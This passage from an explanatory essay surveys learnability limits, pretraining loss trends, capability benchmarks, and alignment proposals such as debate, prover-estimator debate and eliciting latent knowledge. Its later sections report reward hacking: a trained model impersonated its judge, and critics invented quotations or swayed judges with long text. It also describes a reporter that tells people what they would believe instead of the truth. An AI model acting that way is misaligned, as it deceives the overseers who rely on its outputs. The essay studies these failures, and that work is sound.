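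*Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions* (2022) also reports experiments in which extra layers helped networks learn local targets, which depend on only a few inputs, but did not always help with global ones. The pattern persisted with noisy labels and a different loss. Depth helped even on very simple local targets, so its benefit does not come only from expressing complicated functions. Kernel theory for very wide networks did not explain the pattern. However, the targets were again artificial.

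Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite some evidence from photographs. Eugene Belilovsky and colleagues trained image networks one layer at a time, and the results were competitive with ordinary training, even on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each layer had to become useful before the layers above it existed, so the method's success suggests that partial features of photographs correlate with their labels. This evidence is indirect, and it does not establish how strong the correlations are or whether text has similar ones.

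Inferring a task's structure only from the fact that networks learn it would be circular. A stronger test would first measure correlations in the raw data, then use them to predict which tasks a network will learn and how quickly. Some parts of a task may also have more of this structure than others. Ordinary prose contains many partial clues about the next word, but the same body of text may include products of long numbers, and small transformers failed to learn the middle digits of such products when trained on answers alone.

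### Better starting points and better algorithms

Pretraining and better algorithms have also made more objectives practical to optimise. Pretrained weights already compute many useful features, and a pretrained model can produce an otherwise rare behaviour often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Larger networks can make some fitting problems easier.

None of this implies that training will succeed on a random parity. Pretraining data contain no information about a subset chosen at random afterwards, and Abbe and Sandon's bound on noisy gradient descent holds for any starting weights. A language model with access to a computer could still find the subset, but it would do so by writing and running a program for Gaussian elimination, not by gradient descent.

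The best public record of progress in pretraining is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the geometric mean of p rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the most recent of these models.

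*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to this record, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, similarly suggests that two years of delayed research and unused computing capacity took effect at about the same time. Ordinary engineering can account for the acceleration, so it is weak evidence that any fundamental barrier has moved.

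Computing power explains only part of why training succeeds. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Such "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of better data from that of better models by combining public training recipes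 and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. They used small training runs and ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the split may differ for much larger runs or harder skills.

Such efficiency gains extend what training can achieve by an amount that depends on how quickly a target's difficulty grows. In sparse parity with 1,000 inputs, each extra hidden input multiplies the number of SGD steps by about 1,000. If efficiency improved tenfold every year and the gain applied fully to this problem, training could handle one more hidden input every three years.

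### What an average loss can hide

The pretraining loss is an average over every token in the test data, so a skill that affects few tokens barely changes it. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a skill that the model lacks, leaving it to guess between two equally likely options. Guessing adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on each of those tokens, but only 0.000007 to the average. Even in the slow years before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 3,000 times that amount each year.

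If a model learns thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly, even while other skills never improve.

The loss alone does not show whether a model lacks a skill or the data is random. A model's average loss is 0.69 nats both on a fair coin flip and on a parity bit that it has not learned to compute. OpenAI does not know the lowest loss that any model could reach on its data, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

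A model's skills can also improve a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. To show the difference, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

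| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted that comparison.

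A combined capability score is an average too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index, using 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that model m scores

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

on benchmark b, where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

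The single number predicts many scores well, but it misses differences between skills. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The score also leaves out any skill that no benchmark tests. OpenAI's loss is measured on its own code, so it gives little direct information about skills that predicting code does not require.

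## What do alignment methods assume about what training can reach?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and many of its proposals are new training objectives. Such a proposal assumes both that the behaviour that scores best on the objective is the behaviour people want, and that training will find that behaviour or something close enough. Proving the first assumption does not establish the second. For example, gradient descent does not learn large parities even when the reward is exactly right.

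The 2025 research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separates two claims. To argue that a certain kind of training has produced a trustworthy model, AISI would have to show both that the objective rewards correct answers and that the model has learned to do well on it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes a similar division. "Outer alignment" concerns the objective, while "inner alignment" and "training competitiveness" concern what training produces and what it costs.

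### Debate between perfect players

Debate is the best-studied case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for their answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a polynomial-time program to study how much a limited judge could learn this way. If one model gives an answer with evidence, the judge can decide problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect players take polynomially many turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

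For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to a half she has miscounted. Alice must then split that half in the same way. After about seven rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes only about 100 rounds, but Bob has to know which half contains an error every time.

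Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They separately hoped that some form of gradient descent could find approximate equilibria and that training would be stable near them. In their one experiment, a judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose the pixels by tree search, so the experiment tested the game but not whether a network could learn to play it.

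### Comparing proposals at their optimum

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger applied the same kind of analysis to other proposals. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time judge can set up the training so that a model with the best possible score always answers correctly. The table includes the stronger results from a follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

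| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a computer with unlimited time | Amplification or market making with pointers to texts of any length |

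In amplification, a model learns to imitate or satisfy a person who can consult it. In recursive reward modelling, models help people judge other models. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another earns rewards for arguments that change the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question separate copies of its opponent, which cannot coordinate their answers.

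A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that nobody can build a machine that efficiently solves problems outside P. If a proposal's perfect model would solve such problems, nobody can build it, and an argument about its safety does not cover the models that people do build. In one of the proofs, for example, a person works out one step of a long computation and asks the model for the result of the rest. A perfect model answers correctly even when the rest has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but no real training run could get every step right.

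Another commenter replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful. They trust a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it finds the best behaviour given unlimited data and computation. But they agreed that a proposal also needs guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum. A high place in the table is therefore evidence about the objective, but very weak evidence about trained models.

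### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and identified a more specific problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem (*Debate update*, 2020). A dishonest debater can often produce an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into two ranges and claiming that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that this is false, but naming a range that contains a factor would require progress towards factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, nearly every claim is true, so checking a few at random is unlikely to find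 a false one.

The honest debater's argument may also be long, and the dishonest debater can say that it must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two complicated arguments whose individual steps almost always check out. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than following a proof. But they could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no clear way to distinguish them from honest arguments.

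Better optimisation would not solve this problem, because to win by pointing out the flaw, the honest debater would have to do a computation that is infeasible for any program, however it was trained. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computation, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify with the computation they have.

### Making honesty affordable

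*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the rules of debate so that an honest player with limited computation can win even against an opponent with unlimited computation. One model writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest player needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

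People sometimes disagree, so another version lets the first model state probabilities, such as a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent objects, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with the stated probability. The number of judgements does not grow with T, but it is proportional to K², where K measures how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final answer. With the paper's constants, it is roughly 20 million for K = 1, which can be far too many to collect. A version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

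The larger limitation is that the first model has to write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that take very long arguments to justify. If it solves a problem in a million steps, and each step would take another million to explain to a person, the full argument has 10¹² steps. If the model lists only its own steps and explains the one that its opponent challenges, the total falls to two million. But the opponent then has to know which step to challenge, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

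### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short arguments without requiring the honest side to find the flaw. The two players have different roles:

1. The prover gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
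3. The prover chooses one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The game continues with that claim.
4. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false statement into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, and the estimate for that claim is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover divides that claim in the same way, the error in the next round is about one point. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument by being suitably uncertain about every claim.

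An honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10. If two thirds of a large set of studies support a drug and the conclusion depends on the majority, ρ is only 4. A correct argument that is too delicate may lose, which could exclude many mathematical proofs, although a proof assistant could check those separately. The protection against dishonest provers does not require stability. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, because the original one made the main theorem wrong.)

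Stability also affects the strength of the training signal. With d rounds after the first, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is about 1,000 when ρ = 4 and d = 5. A simpler method, in which the opponent challenges one of ten claims at random in each round, would need about 100,000.

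The honest estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows at most polynomially with problem size if each argument has a fixed number of parts. The factor can still be enormous because it includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. For q = 10, this term is about a billion.

The proof constructs the honest estimator by gradient descent, but as the paper acknowledges, nobody can run this procedure. Each step compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists and is not too large, but not whether any feasible training would find it.

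Another theorem shows that the prover is nearly always correct at an equilibrium where it commits to a strategy first and the estimator replies nearly optimally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, to keep its replies nearly optimal. This is sensible, but it cannot be a general guarantee for neural networks, because even local solutions to min-max problems are PPAD-hard to find in the worst case. UK AISI says that developers need some reason to believe that training has reached an equilibrium when it converges, and that standard learning theory provides such a reason only for convex problems.

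They also suggest that developers could use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has worked. This depends on the prover's opponent, the estimator, being well trained, since a prover could earn high rewards for wrong answers against a badly trained one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, which would not need a trained opponent.

### What trained debaters do

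In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator learned to predict those judgements, and the prover trained with reinforcement learning.

Neither player clearly improved. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half. Guan and Hou call this an incentive–optimisation mismatch. The theory assumes well-calibrated estimates, coherent arguments and players that respond well to each other, but training produced none of these.

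They argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their experiment cannot establish this. They updated the prover only once every five iterations and ran the smallest model for at most 100 iterations, so its prover received about 20 updates. After so little training, it unsurprisingly behaved almost the same as the original model. The arguments were also short, and none tested obfuscation. Good incentives did not produce good play in this setup, but they might with much longer training and stronger models.

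Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success with a simpler game and much stronger models. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write solutions to hard mathematics problems and to criticise those solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged whether the final answer was correct. The debate run and a run with the judge alone trained without the true answers, while a third run used them for comparison.

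| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the true answers. More importantly, training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak later in training. Without one, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The two players also seemed to stabilise, without the cycling that can occur in adversarial training.

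Yet training did not reach the honest play that the theory describes. In early tests, critics with no word limit won almost every game by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited criticisms to 150 words, and they think that fooling the judge is probably the default result without some such restriction. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations. When they used the true answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions.

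Debate training can therefore improve a model's answers without reaching an ideal equilibrium. The experiment is also much stronger evidence than Guan and Hou's that gradient methods can make some use of debate. But the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was right, and it may have much less evidence to use when judging questions about values or plans.

The first claim, that the objective rewards the truth, also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people judge more accurately, and combining their weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges got no comparable benefit in most settings, and some became less accurate. If a judge tends to prefer the wrong side, better training only makes the debaters better at winning debates that reward the wrong answer.

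### When two behaviours score equally well

Sometimes the desired behaviour and an undesirable one both get the best possible score. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Someone could use the model to protect a diamond, but a thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The model may represent the theft internally even though the video it predicts shows the diamond in place.

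To find out, developers train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions using the first model's internal state. They can supply correct answers only for situations that people understand. Two very different reporters would fit those answers:

- The direct translator turns what the predictor represents into an answer, and reports that the diamond is gone.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that the diamond is safe.

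The two agree on every training example where people know the truth, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them. The network, the starting weights and any preference the objective adds determine which one training finds.

This is why researchers proposed penalising computation. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a direct translator might only have to look up the result, while a human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the video. If translation takes a billion operations and simulation takes ten billion, a small penalty per operation gives the translator a better score, even though both answer the training questions perfectly.

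The same penalty can favour the human simulator if the predictor uses concepts quite unlike a person's. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, for example, finding a diamond among them could take 100 billion operations. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster, and where some other proposed fixes also fail. A possible reply is that people with AI assistants could reason in more detail, so imitating them would take more computation. Nobody has shown that this computation must grow as fast as the computation needed for translation.

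Even if the translator always receives a smaller penalty, the penalty only changes which reporter scores best. Training still has to find that reporter, and once it has found a human simulator that answers perfectly, the gradient may give little help in replacing the simulator's whole method.

### The cost of agreeing on what to want

A different kind of limit concerns the information that people would have to give an AI system. In 2025 Aran Nayebi modelled alignment as a conversation in which N participants, both people and AI systems, try to reach approximate agreement on M objectives. For some choices of objectives and initial beliefs, they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

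M·N²·log(1/ε)

where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. With ten participants, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.001, this is about a million bits, ignoring constants. That is a small amount of data, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so a list that tried to cover every human value in every situation could be unmanageable. More computing power does not remove the limit, because it applies even to perfectly rational participants. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a smaller set of priorities.

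These bounds are worst-case because they hold for objectives and beliefs chosen to make agreement difficult. Real objectives overlap, however, and a language model has already learned a great deal about human preferences from text. The bounds also measure communication rather than training steps. They therefore rule out a single general guarantee, but provide little evidence about how hard it is to align a particular model for a particular use.

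### Alignment goals that researchers can measure

Training can work well for a goal that is easy to check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, then trained it on a weaker judge's verdicts, with and without a critic. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a model without the instruction but reached a similar peak, probably because solving the problems was the easier way to earn the reward. They call this a relatively mild test and did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training.

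But a measure covers only what its designers thought of and could check. Here it covered only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could still count as correct. In the diamond example, people lack the right answers to exactly the questions that the two reporters would answer differently.
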